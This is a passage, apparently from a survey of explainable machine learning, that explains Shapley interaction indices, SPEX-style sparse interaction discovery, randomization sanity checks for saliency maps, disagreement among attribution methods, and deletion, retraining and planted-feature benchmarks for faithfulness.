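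A feature's opposite effects can also cancel in its Shapley value. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with a alone, 2 with b alone and 1 with both. Adding a to nothing raises the output by 1, and adding it to b lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it changes the output in both cases. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructed functions where even exact Shapley values give 0 to a feature relevant to the prediction and a non-zero score to an irrelevant one. Hama and colleagues showed that, because of interactions, replacing features in order of their Shapley values doesn't always change the output as quickly as possible.

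### How to score interactions

With more than two features, an interaction between a and b may depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the interaction over coalitions of the other features. For a set S of s features, the general formula is:

φ_S = Σ [t! × (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] × Δ_S v(T), summed over every coalition T of the other features

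Here t is the number of features in T. Δ_S v(T) extends the two-feature calculation to any S by adding and subtracting the values for all subsets of S, always keeping the features in T present. When S is a single feature, the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that this index loses efficiency once it includes interactions, meaning its scores need not add up to the output. For AND, the scores are 1/2 for a, 1/2 for b and 1 for the pair, which add up to 2 although the output is 1. For OR, they add up to 0, although the output is also 1.

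*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores the correct total. If the explanation stops at pairs, each feature's own score is the effect of adding it alone to the baseline, and the pairs share everything else, including interactions among three or more features. For AND, each feature scores 0 and the pair scores 1, while for OR each feature scores 1 and the pair scores −1.

Faith-Shap also adds up correctly, but extends KernelSHAP's regression by fitting a term for each pair as well as for each feature. The indices differ when a model contains an interaction larger than the explanation can show. Consider a model that outputs 1 only if three features are all 1, explained with single features and pairs:

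| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The negative scores in Faith-Shap make the sum of all the terms fit the outputs for partial inputs as closely as possible. They don't mean that any feature lowers the output, so reading each term by itself would be misleading.

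Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2020, scores pairs of features in differentiable models. It applies integrated gradients to the model and then to each feature's attribution. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. Applying it to the attribution of x₁, which is x₁x₂/2 at any input, splits that 1/2 into 1/4 for x₁ itself and 1/4 for its interaction with x₂. The attribution of x₂ splits the same way, so the four parts add up to 1. The method needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so users first have to replace the ReLUs with smooth functions.

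### Why the number of terms explodes

A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, so listing every possible interaction soon becomes impractical. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) noted in *SPEX* that existing benchmarks for interaction methods used no more than 20 features, while a movie review can contain hundreds of words.

Estimates also become noisier as the groups grow. Thies and colleagues analysed a sampling method that reuses every model run to estimate every interaction. For groups of k ≥ 2 features out of n, their bound on the variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples. With 100 features, keeping the bound as low for triples as for pairs takes about 100 times as many samples.

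### Finding the few interactions that matter

SPEX assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions have a large effect. It represents the model's output on a masked text as a sum of Fourier terms. Each term belongs to a set of words and is added when an even number of those words are present and subtracted when an odd number are. For AND, the terms for the empty set, a, b and the pair are 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. For OR they are 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4, so the sign of the pair's term distinguishes the two models. Formulas convert these terms into Shapley values and the other indices.

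Kang and colleagues find the large terms without checking every set of words:

1. They choose the masks so that the Fourier terms fall into 256 groups and the model's outputs reveal the sum of each group. Because few terms are large, many groups contain only one.
2. They repeat the measurement after changing selected words from hidden to visible, or the reverse. If a term involves an odd number of the changed words, its sign flips.
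3. The pattern of flips identifies the words in the term, much as a sequence of binary digits identifies a number. An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, allows for small errors.
4. They subtract the terms they have identified, which can leave another large term alone in its group, and repeat the search.

With three groupings and a code that handles sets of about five words, a 1,000-word input requires roughly 38,000 model runs. This is far fewer than the 166 million possible triples, but still too many for everyday use with a large language model.

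Methods that score words separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", while SPEX identified the double negative. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

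Across three data sets, SPEX predicted the models' outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods without interactions. Kang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness. Because the masks hide about half the words, a good score shows that SPEX can reproduce the model's outputs on text with that much missing, which may differ from how the model processes the original.

On questions that require information from several sentences, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations only list sentences, whereas SPEX reports which parts of the input act together. Agreement with the annotations therefore can't confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

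*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity: when a large interaction involves several words, smaller groups of those words usually have large effects too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, dropping one feature from a top interaction left another top interaction more than 80% of the time on average. Boosted decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output on masked inputs and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Butler and colleagues acknowledged that the trees do poorly if interactions are sparse but not nested, and that people find interactions harder to read than single scores.

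ProxySPEX describes the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP calculates Shapley interactions directly from the leaves of the trees and can then estimate a correction for the difference. Across 54 data sets it had lower error than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helps most with pairs and when there are few features. For larger problems, noise in the correction can make the estimate worse, so they recommend using the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, unless the number of samples is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹.

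These methods depend on sparsity, and recent evidence supports it for the language models tested so far. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the top 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the models' outputs on every masked version of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions were close to zero. Checking every masked version is possible only for inputs with few parts, so the evidence for long texts is less direct. Kang and colleagues warned that SPEX can fail where interactions aren't sparse.

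Measuring interactions doesn't always justify the extra model runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for arithmetic problems. A method that scored each head separately, using 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, performed about as well as ProxySPEX, which accounts for interactions, using 500 evaluations over 96 heads. ProxySPEX's developers had used ten times as many evaluations in similar experiments, so the comparison doesn't establish how well it would do with that many.

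## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Any attribution method's scores should depend on the model whose prediction they explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two simple tests of this. One is to replace an image network's weights, which store everything it has learned, with random numbers. The predictions become worthless, so a map that explained the old predictions should change. If it doesn't, it can't help anyone find a mistake in what the network learned.

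### The two tests

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. In one version, they started at the top layer, which computes the class scores, and worked down until the whole network was random. In the other, they randomized a single layer and left the rest as trained. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

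The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on the shuffled labels until it predicts more than 95% of them. The network can only memorise these labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps don't explain the relationship between images and labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

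- Rank correlation with signs shows whether two maps put the pixels in the same order, from most negative to most positive.
- Rank correlation without signs compares the order of the pixels by the size of their scores only.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern.
- The HOG measure compares the directions of the edges in each block of pixels.

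The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. On an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for a trained network and a completely random one. Its maps changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked plausible parts of the image.

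Part of this result was wrong because of a bug in the original code, which kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but their own guided backpropagation maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer, which determines the prediction.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. Similarity measures that ignore the sign of the attributions stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst looking at such a map could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

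Both methods multiply something by the pixel values, which stay the same when the weights change. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) examined the effect of this on digits in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the work. Nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline they score 0 in any network. These shared zeros push the unsigned rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left them out, it dropped to about 0.4, the same as for an image multiplied by two different sets of random numbers. They concluded that the scores did depend on the weights, but agreed that the usual way of drawing the maps hides this.

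### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training data, so it can't explain a prediction. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People expect the evidence for "bird" to be along the bird's outline, so a map that shows the outline is easy to accept as an explanation.

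Edges can appear in a map even when a network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For example, suppose the filter multiplies each pixel in a row by 3 and subtracts twice the pixel to its right. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
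| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Wherever the brightness is constant, the same ReLUs are active and every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge, the filter's output is 3 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −7, so its ReLU switches off, which changes the gradients of the pixels on both sides. The weights 3 and −2 are arbitrary, so the gradients mark the edge even though the filter is untrained. A filter with weights of 1 and 1 would not mark the edge, because all the ReLUs would stay active and every pixel would get a gradient of 2.

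### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* traced the failure of guided backpropagation to the step that discards negative signals. Suppose an untrained network receives a patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0). Its eight filters are two copies each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one copy has a weight of +1 in the class score and the other has a weight of −1.

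The patch activates only the four filters whose first number is positive. The plain gradient is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its weight, which here is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the filters with a weight of −1 and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. Another class would have different weights, but about half of them would still be positive, so the result would look much the same.

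The paper proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input in a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters, while the plain gradient gives random noise. Training makes the recovery partial, because the learned filters ignore patches without the patterns they detect, and this leaves a clean drawing of the object's edges. In one experiment, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

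### Why some relevance rules forget the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause of failure in LRP's alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. This setting passes on only positive shares of relevance, and repeatedly mixing them gradually erases information about where the relevance started.

For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The relevance for the "cat" score starts entirely on the first neuron, and the relevance for the "dog" score starts entirely on the second. Each layer passes two thirds of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other neuron in the layer below.

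| Layers passed | "Cat" relevance | "Dog" relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

Two explanations that start from different relevance can become almost the same after five layers that pass on only positive relevance. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough chain of such layers turns any starting relevance into the same pattern, differing only in overall size. In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one image were nearly identical. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also lost information about the class in their experiments, even though it passes on some negative relevance.

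DeepLIFT and the basic rule of LRP did not have this problem. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT failed like the other methods. Mixing LRP's rules within one network, as people often do, only partly solved the problem. With mixed rules in VGG-16, the later layers could brighten or dim regions of the map but couldn't change the details within them.

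The problem may have gone unnoticed because the standard test photographs each contain one kind of object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still highlights the right object.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argued that both failures occur because all these rules remove negative terms, which turns the map towards the input image. They also showed that the maps respond to some changes in the later layers, losing much of their content when most of the weights there were set to zero instead of randomized. In their view, such a map shows which information from the image the network uses and does not score the pixels. That may help someone see what a network discards, but it doesn't explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

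### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a good method can fail the tests. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a correct map for a trained network should mark it. A map for a random network may mark it too, since the image contains nothing else to mark. The two maps would then agree even though nothing is wrong with the method.

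They therefore designed tasks where they knew what a correct map should show:

- Some digits had their bottom half deleted, and the network had to say which.
- Some digits had a rectangle or a circle added. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape.
- Pairs of photographs appeared side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label.

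Like the plain gradient, guided backpropagation passed in all three cases. For the pair with the espresso, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the tests gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient and may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

The results come from inspecting example maps by eye, without a similarity score. The experiments also compared different networks, and guided backpropagation does depend on the convolutional weights. They did not test the theory's more damaging prediction, that two classes in the same network get nearly the same map.

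The result of the weight test can depend on the network as much as on the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three programs that find objects in photographs, using 15 images, and scored how clearly each map changed. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 but 1 with Faster R-CNN, while integrated gradients scored 7 and 5. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there the method gives the plain gradient.

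### Does the verdict depend on the measurement?

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. For Inception, the maps made without the multiplication looked random after the weights of a few layers were randomized, and their SSIM was about half that of the full version. For BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the maps from both versions changed. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list seems to cancel the effect of the multiplication.

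Kokhlikyan and colleagues advised users to compare the scores with and without multiplication by the input. But the version without the multiplication passes the test by measuring average sensitivity instead of contribution.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, published in 2023 by Binder, Weber and colleagues, criticized randomization tests more generally. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomize the model's weights. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, the class probability fell faster for these methods than for the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. They gave two reasons for the discrepancy.

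The first is that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors compares the patterns in two patches A and B:

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the SSIM. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply that they resemble noise, which improves their result in the test.

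The second reason is that randomizing from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Some networks, such as ResNet, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed completely.

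Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of activations through random weights, and the groups are the same size but one is five times as strong. When the strong group raises the neuron's input, the weak group raises it by at least as much only about 6% of the time. The strongly activated regions of the image therefore usually dominate the map, whatever the weights in the upper layers are. Zheng and colleagues doubted that this explains the insensitivity, because propagating only the weakest 10% of active neurons back from the higher layers gave almost the same maps as propagating the strongest 10%.

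Binder and colleagues accepted that an explanation should change when the weights change, but they objected to ranking methods by how much it changes. Their argument does not apply to one experiment by Sixt and colleagues, which used no random weights. It compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class in the same trained network. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the failing methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest.

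Newer studies confirm that the results of randomization tests depend heavily on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the maps of a method called SplitLRP almost unchanged by rank correlation (1.00) and HOG (0.99), but the SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own explanation map. After full randomization, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the old one, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

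*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two changes to the weight test. One uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. Hedström and colleagues reported that both changes made the results more reliable. The second should also catch a method that returns pure noise, since randomizing the weights can't make that method's map any more complex.

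### What a pass or a failure means

A failed randomization test is informative if the task calls for highlighting different features in the trained and randomized networks, and if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. It shows that the map can't be used to answer questions about the randomized layers. For guided backpropagation those are the later layers, so it is a poor tool for finding out why a network preferred one class, though it may still show which patterns the early layers detect. Adebayo and colleagues similarly concluded that an explanation's insensitivity rules it out only for tasks that need the missing information. Sixt and colleagues gave Alzheimer's disease as a case where losing information from the later layers may not matter much, because the disease affects the whole brain and can be predicted from local detail in a scan.

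Passing these tests shows very little about a method. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and the random-number method is the extreme case. A map can also change with the weights and still give its highest scores to the wrong pixels. A larger change doesn't mean a better method either. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomizing the weights changed the maps of ResNet-101 more than those of the smaller ResNet-18 for every method except Grad-CAM, so the same method can look better or worse depending on network size. Researchers have since extended the comparison with random networks to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into simpler parts.

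## When attribution methods disagree, can a test show which is right?

Several attribution methods pass the randomization tests and still give different scores for the same prediction, so a user has to decide which to believe. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied how often this happens and how people respond. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

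### What counts as disagreement

All but one of the data scientists thought that the raw scores of different methods couldn't be compared, because LIME gives the weights of a linear model and SHAP gives Shapley values. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan and another in which it counted against denial.

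Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, suppose that one method scores a loan application as income 5, debt −4, age 2 and savings 1, and another scores it as income −0.6, age 0.5, debt −0.4 and savings 0.1. Ranking the features by size and taking the top three gives:

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
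| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orderings of chosen features (here all four) | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

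They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four data sets. On COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants when explaining a neural network. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The methods also tended to disagree more on data with more features.

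In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were the theory behind a method or the date of its paper (33%) and a match with intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours the explanation that hides any unexpected behaviour.

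Fourteen of the participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Twelve of them either followed a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, or had no way to decide. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Why the methods disagree

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* showed that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model around the input. They differ in how they measure the error of the fit and in which altered inputs it covers:

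| Method | Altered inputs that the linear fit covers |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus vanishingly small random noise |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus noise of a fixed size |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled down very slightly |
| Integrated gradients | The input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 |
| Occlusion | Copies that differ by one feature |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Copies with random sets of features removed, each with its own weighting |

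Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

The choice matters in the saturation example. The gradient of 0 correctly predicts the effect of a small change in x, and integrated gradients' score of 1 correctly predicts the effect of setting x to 0, but neither predicts both.

The paper proved a general version, which it calls a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate for one set of altered inputs, there is always another set on which its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear approximation to the whole model. It therefore makes sense to ask which method is best only after specifying which changes to the input matter.

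The scheme also accounts for a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, agreed strongly with each other. So did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both measure contribution. Methods from different pairs disagreed.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* recommends methods that exactly recover a linear model. The gradient and SmoothGrad return such a model's weights, while integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP return the weights multiplied by the input. For continuous features, the paper therefore recommends the gradient, SmoothGrad, or integrated gradients without the multiplication. These methods suit someone who wants the model's weights rather than each feature's contribution to the output.

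### Training models so that explanations agree

Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks with an extra penalty for low correlation between the gradient and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that the penalty did not involve, for example from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity price data, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

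The penalty could have increased agreement by making the scores meaningless. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the electricity data. LIME put a random column among its top five features 11.8% of the time for ordinary networks and 9.1% of the time for networks trained with the penalty, so by this measure the scores had not become less informative.

The penalty also made the networks closer to linear. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, did the same but hardly improved agreement. Sensitivity and contribution can rank features differently even in a linear model, as they do in 3a + 2b, so linearity isn't enough to make methods agree.

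Two methods can agree and both be wrong. Retraining doesn't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

### Deletion and insertion tests

The most popular tests of faithfulness change the input but not the model. The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE, replaces pixels in the order the attribution method ranks them, highest first, and plots the class probability as it falls. A small area under the curve means a good ranking. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Hama and colleagues ranked the pixels of an albatross photograph with integrated gradients and got a deletion area of 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the pixels had to be replaced before the network stopped recognizing the bird.

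For 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, setting b to 0 first takes the output from 11 to 3 and then to 0. Setting a to 0 first takes it from 11 to 8 and then to 0. If the output is plotted against the fraction of inputs removed, with straight lines between the points, the areas under the two curves are 4.25 and 6.75. A smaller area is better in this test, so the ranking by contribution, which puts b first, does better. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores for a and b of (3, 8) and (0, 11) get the same result.

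The result changes if the test adds the same amount of noise to each feature instead of setting it to 0. A change in a now moves the output more than an equal change in b, which favours the ranking by gradient. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that, for linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion do best when the test replaces features with zeros, while the gradient and SmoothGrad do best when it adds uniform noise. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* found the same split in an experiment with a neural network that predicted life expectancy. A deletion test therefore partly measures how closely its way of altering features matches the one built into the attribution method.

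Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the missing pixels. The insertion ranking was more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still far from the training data. Methods that quickly made the image look normal to the network therefore did well whatever the replacement was. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues proposed generating, for each network, a replacement image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive, which balanced the two aims better.

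Deletion tests also mishandle interactions between features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when either of two features is enough for a model's prediction and both are present, whichever one the test removes first looks useless.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate how much accuracy falls because removing pixels loses information from how much it falls because the altered images look unfamiliar to the network. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar, and the remaining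 pixels still held a lot of information.

Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images for each method and percentage, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

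If the ranking was good, the new networks should do badly. With 90% of the pixels replaced on ImageNet, the results were:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Plain SmoothGrad was no better than random, and on photographs of food it did worse than a single gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of the mean.

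Part of the difference comes from ranking pixels by signed value, which puts those with large negative gradients last, although they may matter as much as those with large positive ones. But squaring a single gradient gave results only slightly better than random, and Hooker and colleagues did not know why squaring and averaging together worked so well. They noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can learn to fill small gaps more easily than to replace a missing object. A map may therefore score well on the test for being compact as well as for being faithful.

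The main objection is that the retrained network isn't the one the attributions explained. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only feature x₁. If a new model trained without x₁ reaches the same accuracy using x₂, the test counts the attribution to x₁ as wrong even though it is correct. Hooker and colleagues accepted that accuracy can hold steady either because the ranking is poor or because features are redundant. They regarded a fall in accuracy as much better evidence, and removed pixels in stages to catch the point where the last of a redundant group disappears.

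In a small artificial test with 4 informative features out of 16, retraining correctly showed that the worst possible ranking was poor, since accuracy stayed level until removal reached the informative features. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even for that ranking.

Retraining has other weaknesses. The shape of the missing region could reveal the class, since a network might learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) also pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that the test scores a method over a whole data set and cannot show whether a particular map is right.

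### Planting the answer

All of these tests try to judge methods without knowing the correct attribution. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that they usually give only a rough idea of how methods compare. The alternative is to build data for which the correct attribution is known.

It is hard to build a test in which the correct attribution is known. In an earlier benchmark with pictures of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label, and the designers assumed that a correct map would mark the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could classify accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone, so the correct map was unknown. They fixed this by giving each photograph a random label, so the bird in it no longer predicted the label, and then altering the photographs with one label, for instance by adding a watermark. Any network with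 nearly perfect accuracy must then be using the watermark or its absence.

Researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species in images altered with a watermark, blurring, or a change in brightness, hue or pixel noise. For the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate, they measured the share of total attribution that fell inside the altered region, which should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the altered regions covered an average of 40% of the image, so a map of random numbers would score 40%. The methods were often better at marking a watermark that was present than the place where one was missing, and none reliably found the less visible alterations.

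One test of attention weights used beer reviews with random labels and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on these words. But they received only 8.6% of the attention, while making up 7.9% of the text.

Other benchmarks establish the correct answer in different ways. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of models in which one was known to rely more on a feature than the other, and found that some methods were more likely to mark unimportant features as important. *AttributionLab* (2023) used entirely synthetic settings, which the paper acknowledges may look primitive beside real data. A method that misses a watermark the network certainly uses is clearly wrong, though one that finds it may still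 fail on subtler features. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise developers to first train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

It also matters whether the planted answer identifies the features the model uses or those that determine the outcome in the data. In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) compared their method for decision trees with LIME and TreeSHAP on simulated data, scoring each by whether it found the features that determined the outcome. A faithful attribution can fail that test if the model has learned the wrong features.

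### The tests disagree with one another

Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the tests were reliable. They used one network trained on small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on what replaced the pixels. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should leave the prediction intact, the order reversed and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour has little effect on the prediction.

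Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. A good average score is therefore little help in choosing a method for the next image. The results come from a single network, and the paper presents them as proof only that such tests can be unreliable.

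*DocXEval* (2026) found the same problem when it compared faithfulness measures on models that interpret documents. Some measures had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, but two measures, including infidelity, had no correlation with any of the rest. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change.

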